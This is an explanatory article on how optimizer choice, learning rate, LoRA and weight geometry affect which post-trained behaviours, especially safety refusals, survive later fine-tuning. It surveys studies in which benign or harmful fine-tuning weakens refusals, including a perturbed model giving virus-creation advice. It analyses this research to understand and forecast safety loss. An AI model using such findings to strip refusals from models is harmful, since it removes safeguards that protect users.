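# What optimizer implicit bias predicts about which post-trained behaviours survive further training

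## Why the choice of optimizer can decide what a model forgets

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. The optimizer is the rule that sets how far, and in which direction, each weight moves. Two optimizers can teach a model the same new task equally well but leave it with different weights, and so with different behaviour on whatever the task did not cover. Implicit bias is an optimizer's tendency to reach one solution rather than another when several fit the training data equally well.

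Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to keep a certain character, and then train it again for another purpose. The model often loses part of what it learned earlier. If implicit bias has regular effects, someone who knows the optimizer and its settings might be able to predict which behaviours the model will lose.

### How a model comes to be trained again

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Refusals, instruction following and a consistent tone come largely from post-training.

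*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models, describes development as a sequence in which each stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a recipe that applies eight such stages to a single pretrained model. Developers also repeat stages. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then through both again, with the second round of fine-tuning using the model's own best outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as one pipeline run twice. After release, companies and researchers fine-tune models further on their own data.

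Nearly every training run after the first starts from a model that already does something its developers wanted. Here, "the later run" means the further training whose effects we want to predict, and an "old behaviour" is anything the model already does when that run begins. "Forgetting" is the loss of an old behaviour or capability during the later run. The term covers both a model that stops refusing harmful requests and one that gets worse at arithmetic, but evidence about arithmetic may not apply to refusals. Most of the theory of forgetting is based on tests of general capabilities.

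### Harmless data and weakened refusals

This became a safety problem in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increases were somewhat smaller with Dolly, from 0.6% to 12.1% and from 4.5% to 23.9%. Neither collection is meant to teach a model to answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations: the models forgot some of their earlier safety training, or being helpful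 is inherently in tension with being harmless.

Both of those models are now several generations old, but the effect also appears in newer ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models and several datasets, with three runs for each pairing. Most of the runs used LoRA, which keeps the weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. Single-task datasets mostly left refusals unchanged, although a set of school mathematics problems raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points.

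The kind of data matters a great deal, but it does not fully determine the outcome. The three runs for each model and dataset differed only in their random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. Their harmful compliance still differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

Deliberate changes to the training settings can matter too. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) kept Dolly as the training data and adjusted the learning rate, batch size and related settings. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate fell from about 16% to under 5%, while its score on an instruction-following test stayed similar. (They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, which is cruder than using a judge model.) They also found that ORCA, another instruction dataset, caused almost no loss of refusals, so "instruction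 data" is too coarse a category to forecast from. But the Dolly result is hard to explain by data alone, since the data did not change, so some of the loss must depend on how the run moves the weights.

### The parts of a training run

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the training data. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate, or step size, scales each move.

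Computing the gradient on all the data before every step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples each time. The batch size is the number of examples in each batch, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Gradient noise is the random difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient on all the data.

Most language-model training uses more elaborate rules than plain gradient descent. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total or average of recent ones, so steady slopes build up and slopes that keep changing sign cancel out. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In common cases this ratio is close to plus or minus one, so a weight on a gentle slope moves about as far as a weight on a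 steep one. Plain gradient descent instead moves each weight in proportion to its slope.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) separated this shrinkage from Adam's gradient update, and the resulting optimizer, AdamW, is now a standard choice. Because weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their values at the start of the later run, it doesn't specifically protect old behaviours. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, changes which weight updates are possible. *LoRA* (2021) describes freezing the pretrained weights and training pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to each layer, which greatly reduces the number of trainable values.

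The Hessian of a loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measure how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. Sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most steeply, and a region of low sharpness is called flat. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that plain gradient descent becomes unstable if sharpness rises above 2 divided by the step size, and that training typically runs close to that limit. Each loss has its own Hessian, so the new task's loss may be flat in a direction where the old behaviour's loss curves steeply. That possibility makes forgetting hard to detect from the training loss.

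### Two weights and one equation

Implicit bias appears even in a model with two weights, x and y. Suppose the new task requires 2x + y = 4, and the loss is half the squared error, (2x + y − 4)²/2. The weights start at (0, 1). With one equation and two unknowns, every point on the line 2x + y = 4 is a perfect solution.

The gradient at the start is (−6, −3). Its x component is twice its y component because x counts twice as much as y in the equation. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.6, 1.3), then to (0.9, 1.45), halving the remaining error with each step. Since x always moves twice as far as y, the weights travel along a straight line and end at (1.2, 1.6).

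If the optimizer uses only the sign of each slope, it raises both weights by 0.1 at every step, because both slopes are negative. After ten steps it stops at (1, 2). Both end points fit the new task exactly.

Suppose also that an old behaviour of the model worked best at y = 1, and that moving y away from 1 raises that behaviour's loss by h(y − 1)²/2, where h is the loss's curvature. Gradient descent has moved y by 0.6, which raises the old behaviour's loss by 0.18h. The sign-based optimizer has moved y by 1, which raises it by 0.5h, nearly three times as much. The training loss is zero in both cases, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

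| End point | How the weights got there | Loss on the new task | Damage if the old behaviour depends on y | Damage if it depends on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | Gradient descent | 0 | 0.18h | 0.72h |
| (1, 2) | Signs only | 0 | 0.5h | 0.5h |
| (1.5, 1) | Moving x alone | 0 | 0 | 1.125h |

If the old behaviour had instead worked best at x = 0, the ranking of the two optimizers would reverse (last column). Forecasting what a model will forget therefore requires knowing both the optimizer's bias and which directions in weight space the old behaviour depends on. The point in the bottom row, (1.5, 1), satisfies the new task and leaves the y-dependent behaviour untouched, so the task did not require the model to forget, but neither optimizer reached that point.

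*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version of the gradient-descent result. In a linear model with more weights than examples and a loss such as squared error, gradient descent that reaches a perfect fit ends at the solution nearest its starting point in straight-line distance, whatever the learning rate or batch size. This happens because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions those inputs span. In the example, the only such direction is (2, 1).

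*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) points out that the sign-based rule is exactly Adam with its running averages switched off. It also shows that the rule is steepest descent when the size of a step is measured by the largest change to any single weight. By that measure (1, 2) is the nearer solution, with a largest change of 1 compared with 1.2 for the other. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that optimizers do not always end at the solution nearest by their own measure of distance, even for linear models, and that the end point can then also depend on the step size. So there is no ready formula for where Adam will finish.

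The ranking in the example does not carry over to language models either. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining-style text. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with SGD forgot considerably more than those trained with the other optimizers they tried. The two-weight model shows that the optimizer can determine what survives, but experiments are needed to find out which optimizer does better in a real network.

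### Which runs keep the old behaviour?

Anyone planning a later run wants to know which runs keep the old behaviour among those that learn the new task equally well. Learning must be equal because a run may forget little simply by learning little. Researchers therefore often compare runs at matched loss, the point at which each has reached the same training loss on the new task. Runs matched this way could still differ in several other quantities.

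Which optimizer forgets less depends partly on where the run starts. If the example starts at (1, 1) instead, where the old y-dependent behaviour is just as intact, gradient descent ends at (1.4, 1.2) and does damage of 0.02h, a ninth of the earlier figure. A real checkpoint also reflects the optimizer that produced it. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix, and then fine-tuned each model with both. Each model had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when it was fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it.

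Step size does not affect where gradient descent ends in the two-weight model, which is linear. In a neural network, the gradients change direction as the weights move, so large and small steps follow different paths. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights each. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on tests of general capability. Those tests did not include refusals. Gradient noise, which is greater with smaller batches, may also lead runs to different weights.

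An optimizer's geometry, meaning how it implicitly measures the size of a weight change, may also affect what a model forgets. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they reach. They suggest that an optimizer could be designed to favour solutions that resist forgetting. Their evidence is small in scale. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to classify handwritten digits, two classes at a time. Its accuracy on earlier pairs fell much more sharply under Adam than under Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap.

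Restricting how the weights can move, as LoRA does, also changes the geometry, and the two-weight model gives no reason to expect such a restriction to be safe in itself. Freezing y ends the run at (1.5, 1) with no damage, but freezing x instead forces y to move to 4, which causes damage of 4.5h.

The training objective comes before all of these, since it determines which solutions count as equally good. If the loss in the example included a term for the old behaviour, the only minimum would be at (1.5, 1), and any optimizer that reached a minimum would end there. Implicit bias determines which of the equally good solutions an optimizer reaches. A language model's objective leaves many such solutions, because no developer can write a loss term for every behaviour worth keeping.

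## Estimating the damage from distance and curvature

In the two-weight example, we could easily compute the damage because we had a formula for the old behaviour's loss. We have no such formula for a language model, but when the weight changes are small, we can approximate the damage well using only how far the weights moved and how strongly the old loss curves in that direction.

Write θ for the weights before the later run, Δ for the change the run makes, and L for the old loss. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

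L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where ∇L is the gradient of the old loss and H is its Hessian. If earlier training continued until the old loss had nearly stopped falling, the gradient is close to zero and the first term drops out. The rest can be split into distance and direction:

damage ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ, with κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖².

Here ‖Δ‖ is the straight-line distance moved, and κ is the directional curvature, meaning how fast the slope of the old loss changes along Δ. Sharpness is the largest value κ can take, so it gives only an upper bound on the damage.

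In the two-weight example, gradient descent moved the weights by (1.2, 0.6), a squared distance of 1.8, and the sign-based rule moved them by (1, 1), a squared distance of 2. The squared distances are nearly equal, but the directional curvature of the y-dependent behaviour was 0.2h along the first path and 0.5h along the second, which gives the damages of 0.18h and 0.5h calculated earlier. Moving x alone covered the greatest squared distance, 2.25, and did no damage.

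Liu and colleagues use this expansion, one weight matrix at a time, to explain why matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining optimizer reduces forgetting. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the expansion directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on computer code, put each run's actual weight change into the formula, and compared the result with the measured rise in pretraining loss. The estimate was usually too high. It was close at small fine-tuning learning rates, but looser at large ones and for models pretrained on more text. It therefore seems to work as a rough upper bound on the damage to general capabilities.

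### The same estimate for a behaviour

To apply the estimate to refusals, one can compare a model's answers before and after the later run using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers sampled from the old model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the old model divided by its probability under the new one. It is never negative and is zero when the two models agree, so its minimum is at Δ = 0, where its slope is zero.

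The Hessian of the KL divergence at that minimum is the Fisher information matrix, F. It is the average of ggᵀ over answers drawn from the model, where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. A direction has high Fisher information if a small step along it changes the answer probabilities a lot. The damage to the behaviour is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, the earlier formula with F in place of H.

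Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability p = 0.99, and a single number z, the log-odds of refusing, determines p. The Fisher information for z is p(1 − p), which here is 0.0099, and z starts at about 4.6. If the later run lowers z by 1, the estimated damage is ½ × 0.0099 × 1², or about 0.005. The exact KL divergence is 0.007, and the model still refuses 97.3% of the time. If the run lowers z by 4.6, the model refuses only half the time. The estimate is then 0.10, but the exact KL divergence is 0.64.

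The estimate was usually too high for pretraining loss, but it can be far too low for a refusal. The quantity p(1 − p) is small when the model is nearly certain, and is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. The loss is therefore nearly flat around a confident refusal and gets steeper as the weights move away.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a pattern of this kind in a real model. Extra safety training lowered the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer, while the middle layers became flatter still. The equivalent figure for a set of science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure of refusals to this renewed sharpness. But the sharpness may partly be a consequence of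 that failure, since in the one-number example it rises whenever refusal becomes less certain, whatever the cause. Either way, a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning can go out of date within 100 examples.

KL divergence also limits how far a refusal rate can move. By Pinsker's inequality, the average change in the probability of refusing is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence on a set of harmful requests is 0.02, the refusal rate on those requests can change by at most 10 percentage points.

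### Why a random update should be nearly harmless

In a large model, a random direction will almost certainly be nearly orthogonal to the few that matter for a given behaviour. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. For a random step of length η in a model with n weights, the expected damage is η²/2 times the average eigenvalue of F. The share of the step's squared length that falls within any d chosen directions is close to d/n.

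If a model has a billion weights and its refusals depend on only 100 directions in weight space, each with curvature 10, a random step of length 1 causes expected damage of 0.0000005. A step of the same length with 1% of its squared length in those 100 directions causes damage of 0.05, which is 100,000 times as much.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares random and trained changes to models stored at 4 bits per weight, where rounding leaves each weight a small interval in which it can move without changing the stored file. Random changes that used a quarter of this interval raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 11.34 to 11.39. An update from an unstable training run, clipped to fit the same intervals, raised it to about two million. The clipped update could move weights four times as far, but that multiplies the second-order estimate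 of damage by only 16, so most of the difference must come from the direction of the change. The paper also estimated how much new knowledge a model could absorb using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights, and this estimate was wrong by a factor of up to 383.

Real updates differ from random ones because they follow gradients, and gradients are largest along directions that change the model's outputs. Those outputs depend on internal components that old behaviours also use. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (Shu, Mu and Dai, 2026) gives an exact comparison between ordinary gradient steps and zeroth-order steps. Zeroth-order methods estimate a gradient by measuring how the loss changes when the weights move slightly in a few random directions, so their steps are largely random. The comparison sets the expected squared length of such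 a step equal to that of an ordinary gradient step. Under the quadratic estimate, the ordinary step then does more damage exactly when the old loss curves more along the gradient than it does on average across all directions, and less damage when it curves less.

They then tested a method that computes the true gradient and partly randomises it within blocks of weights. They used LoRA to train T5, an older language model, on text-classification tasks one after another. Across three task orders, forgetting fell from 35.6 to 7.0 points, from 37.0 to 6.6 and from 50.6 to 17.8, while accuracy on the latest task stayed about the same or improved. This is what we would expect if ordinary gradients point in directions of above-average curvature. But randomness can also slow learning. In a model with a billion weights, a zeroth-order step along one random direction makes on average only about a thirty-thousandth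 as much progress along the gradient as an ordinary step of the same length.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues argue that a training run will drift into the sensitive directions even if its first gradient avoids them. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of training, H_new that loss's Hessian, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions.

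1. **Few sensitive directions.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the new task's gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at an appreciable rate: ‖F^½ P H_new g‖ ≥ γ. The factor F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its Fisher information.

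A model with two weights shows how the drift arises. Let w be a weight that improves the new task and s a weight on which refusals depend. Both start at 0, and the new task's loss is −w + 0.1ws. At the start the loss has no slope along s, so the first step doesn't change s. When w reaches 1, the slope along s is 0.1, and training is pushing s down. Since w grows in proportion to training time t, so does the speed of s, and the distance s has moved grows as 0.05t². If the old behaviour has curvature 10 along s, the damage is ½ × 10 × (0.05t²)², or 0.0125t⁴. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, from 0.0125 at t = 1 to 0.2 at t = 2.

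If the new loss had sloped along s from the start, s would have moved in proportion to t and the damage would have grown as t², so doubling the time would have quadrupled the damage.

The general derivation follows the same route. Springer and colleagues use gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights move with velocity −g. Their acceleration is H_new g, because the gradient changes as they move. For short times,

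θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½t² H_new g + terms of order t³.

Initial orthogonality makes the sensitive part of the first term small, and curvature coupling keeps the sensitive part of the second term large. The drift into the sensitive directions, weighted by F^½, is therefore at least γt²/2 minus smaller terms. The damage is half the square of this drift, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8.

A fourth-power curve is almost flat at first and then climbs steeply. This would fit reports of refusals that hold for several steps and then fail suddenly. It could also produce what looks like a safety basin, a region around an aligned model within which measured safety barely changes.

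### When the fourth power applies

The quartic term dominates only once coupling causes more drift than the first gradient's small overlap does. Springer and colleagues' main text gives the threshold as t = 2ε/γ. The proof in their appendix includes a factor that the main text omits, and gives t = 2√λ_max ε/γ, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. In the example, if the new loss starts with a slope of 0.01 along s, the two contributions are equal at t = 0.2, matching the appendix formula. The main-text formula gives 0.06.

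Nor can t be too large, because the expansion ignores terms of order t³ in the drift. The proof also has a gap at small t. The error in the second-order damage estimate grows with the cube of the distance moved, and so with t³, which can exceed a quartic term when t is small enough. The proof as written therefore does not establish the law down to t = 0, although the corollary asserts it there. The law requires t to be large enough for coupling to dominate but small enough for the neglected terms to remain small.

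Springer and colleagues' headline result, that damage grows at least as fast as λγ²t⁴, also contains an extra factor of λ. Their formal definition of γ already includes curvature through F^½, and their proof ends with γ²t⁴. In the example, γ² is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct 0.0125t⁴. Multiplying by λ again would make the forecast ten times too high. The λ would belong only if γ measured plain distance, as it does in their informal summary.

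The basic argument treats F as fixed. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during the run, which adds a correction that also grows as t². The printed bound then guarantees quartic growth only if γ is more than twice the constant that describes the rotation. This requirement may matter in practice, because Guo and colleagues found a large change in the last layer after only 100 examples.

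### The overlap score and seven datasets

Springer and colleagues tested two claims that are easier to check, using Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, both small chat models. They did not measure γ or test whether damage grows as the fourth power of time. The first claim they tested is that refusals depend on few directions. From gradients on 100 safe answers, they computed a compressed Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, and its eigenvalues fell off sharply. Some of that drop would appear in any model, because a matrix made from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is more informative because they used 100 examples each for refusals and for science questions. The top eigenvalue made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. Refusals look more concentrated, though the difference is one of degree.

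The other claim is that greater overlap with these directions is associated with more harmful answers. To compute the overlap score, the researchers compress a finished run's weight change with the same random projection they used for the Fisher matrix F, then calculate ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the compressed change. This is the second-order damage estimate without the factor of ½. They fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, and another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

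| Training data | Qwen3, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
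| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The overlap score did fairly well under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The two bad-advice datasets had overlap patterns similar to those of the openly harmful one, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The score did less well on Alpaca Top 100, a set of Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. This set made both models much more harmful, yet its overlap score did not clearly differ from those of the ordinary datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca data could explain this. The mathematics problems also fit poorly, because they left the fully fine-tuned Qwen model with a harmfulness score of 3.42, not far below the bad-advice datasets.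 The overlap score therefore separates kinds of data better than it ranks their harm.

The score showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA, a very common way to fine-tune open models. The proposed explanation, which is still a conjecture, is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, making overlap with the original Fisher matrix less meaningful.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. It can be computed before any safety test, but it requires the finished weight change, so someone planning a run would have to do at least a pilot run first.

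### The claim that damage is inevitable

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but their theorem does not establish that a particular model and dataset meet that condition. Even if they do, a small γ could make the guaranteed damage too slight for any safety test to detect.

Their table is hard to reconcile with the broader statement that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness. LLaMA scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems, compared with 1.11 with no fine-tuning. The larger survey of benign fine-tuning described earlier also found that single-task datasets mostly left refusals unchanged.

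Guo and colleagues even recorded improvements. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 2.4% after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples. For Qwen2.5-7B the rate fell from 7.3% to 4.5%. The second-order estimate cannot produce an improvement, because it assumes the starting model is already optimal and ΔᵀFΔ is never negative. But a model that answers 6.2% of harmful requests is not optimal, so the old loss still has a slope, and further training may happen to move down it.

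After 5,000 examples, the LoRA rates had risen to 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Full fine-tuning on only 100 examples had already raised Llama's rate to 75.4%, but that run was harsh enough to cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The LoRA and full runs had the same number of epochs but were not matched on training loss, so LoRA may have done less harm partly because the model learned less.

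One result supports the warning about initial orthogonality. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on them still raised Llama's harmful-response rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Choosing low-conflict examples therefore reduced the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. This evidence is indirect, because resemblance to harmful gradients is a different quantity from overlap with the Fisher directions.

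In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether a distinct set of safety directions exists at all. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which alignment training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This part increased both mathematical performance and harmfulness more than an equally large part in random directions did. When they instead removed those directions from an update trained on mixed data, usefulness and harmfulness fell together.

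These directions come from weight differences, so they need not coincide with the top eigenvectors of F. The Alignment Instability Condition requires only that refusals depend on few directions, and other things can depend on them too. But if general learning also uses these directions, a useful later run may overlap with them from its first step. Damage would then grow as t², and curvature coupling would not be needed to explain it. Measuring damage at several points early in a run could distinguish this initial overlap from curvature coupling, provided the first gradient's overlap with these directions was known.

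### What gradient flow leaves out

Under gradient flow, the starting weights and the loss determine the whole path, and the learning rate affects only how quickly a run moves along it. Two runs that stop at the same point have therefore done the same damage, even if their learning rates differed.

This is enough to explain some effects of the learning rate. *DataRx* (2026) reports that raising it from 0.00002 to 0.0002 increased the loss of safety in three models on most tasks. The higher rate also generally improved accuracy on the new task, which suggests that those runs had simply gone further. Multiplying t by ten would multiply damage by 100 under the quadratic law and by 10,000 under the quartic law, as long as the law held. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness levelled off at learning rates above 0.00005.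 Power laws don't level off, so those runs had presumably left the range where a short-time expansion is useful.

Rofin and colleagues found that the learning rate matters for general capabilities even at matched loss. Gradient flow cannot explain this, because if the loss falls steadily along a single path, two runs at the same loss are at the same point. The difference must come from something gradient flow leaves out, such as the finite size of steps, Adam's rescaling of each weight's update, or gradient noise.

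The effect of noise depends differently on the learning rate. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them with Adam on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, after a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate. Their internal representations of those rules lasted orders of magnitude longer, decaying after a number of steps inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

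The two exponents differ because random steps partly cancel. Steps that all point the same way cover a distance equal to the learning rate times the number of steps, which is gradient-flow time. For random steps, the squared distance grows with the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. If one run uses ten times the learning rate of another and a tenth of the steps, both cover the same gradient-flow time, but noise contributes ten times as much squared distance in the first run. At equal directional curvature, the second-order estimate of the damage from noise is also ten times as large.

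It is less clear that this slow drift removes refusals. The full runs by Guo and colleagues on 100 examples lasted only 25 updates, and training on ten safety examples afterwards brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. This looks much more like fast suppression of refusals than slow loss of what supports them.

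## Measuring a model before and after the run

The Fisher matrix describes how a behaviour responds to very small weight changes, but a real run may change the weights much more. A more direct method is to change the weights by a known amount, repeat the safety test, and then try a larger change. A plot of measured safety against the distance moved is called a safety landscape. Making one by moving the weights in random directions requires neither second derivatives nor a pilot run.

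### Drawing a safety landscape

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew these plots for four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Starting from a model's weights θ, they chose a random direction d and plotted

f(α) = S(θ + αd),

where S is the harmful-response rate. They scaled d separately in each layer to match the length of that layer's weights, so at α = 0.1 every layer has moved by a tenth of its own length. At each point along the line the model answered 80 harmful requests, and any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as harmful.

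All four models had a region around the original weights, which Peng and colleagues named the safety basin, where the harmful-response rate barely changed. Further out, the rate rose almost in a single step. Llama-2 could still write fluently just outside the basin. When its weights were moved by a quarter of each layer's length in one direction, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly but also gave advice on creating and distributing computer viruses. When they were moved the same distance in the opposite direction, it still refused to give that advice. At twice the distance, it produced nonsense in both directions.

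Peng and colleagues reduce a landscape to a single score, VISAGE, by averaging the gap between 100% and the measured harmful-response rate over α from −0.5 to 0.5. They propose it as a forecast of how well a model's safety will withstand fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%, which agrees with the VISAGE ranking. This is thin evidence, because it covers two models whose harmful-response rates differed by four points, and the training data were harmful rather than ordinary. The paper also gives Vicuna's VISAGE score as 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another.

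The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, as well as on the weights. Removing the prompt lowered the score of an early version of Mistral-7B from 74 to 21. A landscape is therefore useful only if it is measured with the prompt that the model will have in deployment.

### Why the bottom of the basin looks flat

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the method to general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as refusals. They added independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The mathematics and general-knowledge scores of Qwen2.5-7B did not change up to σ = 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.45 at σ = 0.005 and to zero at σ = 0.006.

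Among six Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones had wider basins. The model with 0.5 billion weights barely had a basin, and the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The exact width is harder to establish because the paper's figures for the safety basin of Qwen2.5-7B range from 0.001 to 0.03, and differences in definition explain only some of that range.

The flat bottom depends partly on how the test is scored. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but a smooth curve when they used the likelihood of the correct answer. This may be because, as in the one-number refusal model from the previous section, a model that always gives its most likely response keeps refusing as the probability of refusal falls, until it drops below one half. Chen and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation, because the wording of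 answers inside a basin often changed while the answers stayed correct.

The harmful-response rate may stay the same while the margin shrinks. Someone forecasting damage should also record the probability of refusal, because it changes earlier.

### Directions that random noise misses

A later run doesn't move the weights at random. Chen and colleagues also drew landscapes along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to a copy fine-tuned on Alpaca, and the basins were narrower than in random directions. When they searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed after a very short move. They then compared the gradients from two sets of coding examples, one with hidden security flaws and one without. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from the flawed code, but the general-knowledge basin was about equally wide along both. A run can therefore move a model out of the safety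 basin while its general test scores remain good.

Distances alone can be misleading. Noise with σ = 0.003 across seven billion weights has a length of about 251, whereas one Alpaca run moved the weights by 3.1 and a run on harmful answers moved them by only 0.07. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. But the radius of 251 was measured in random directions, so it is weak evidence of how far training can move the weights before they leave the basin.

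Their own theorem shows how large the gap is. Let p be the average score of noisy copies of the original model. After a weight change of length ‖Δ‖, noisy copies of the new model must score on average at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of just 0.003 lowers the guaranteed score to 0.61. The run on harmful answers moved more than twenty times as far, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing about it. The bound is this weak because it has to hold in the worst direction, where the noise typically reaches a distance of only σ. Across all n weights together, the noise has a length of about σ√n.

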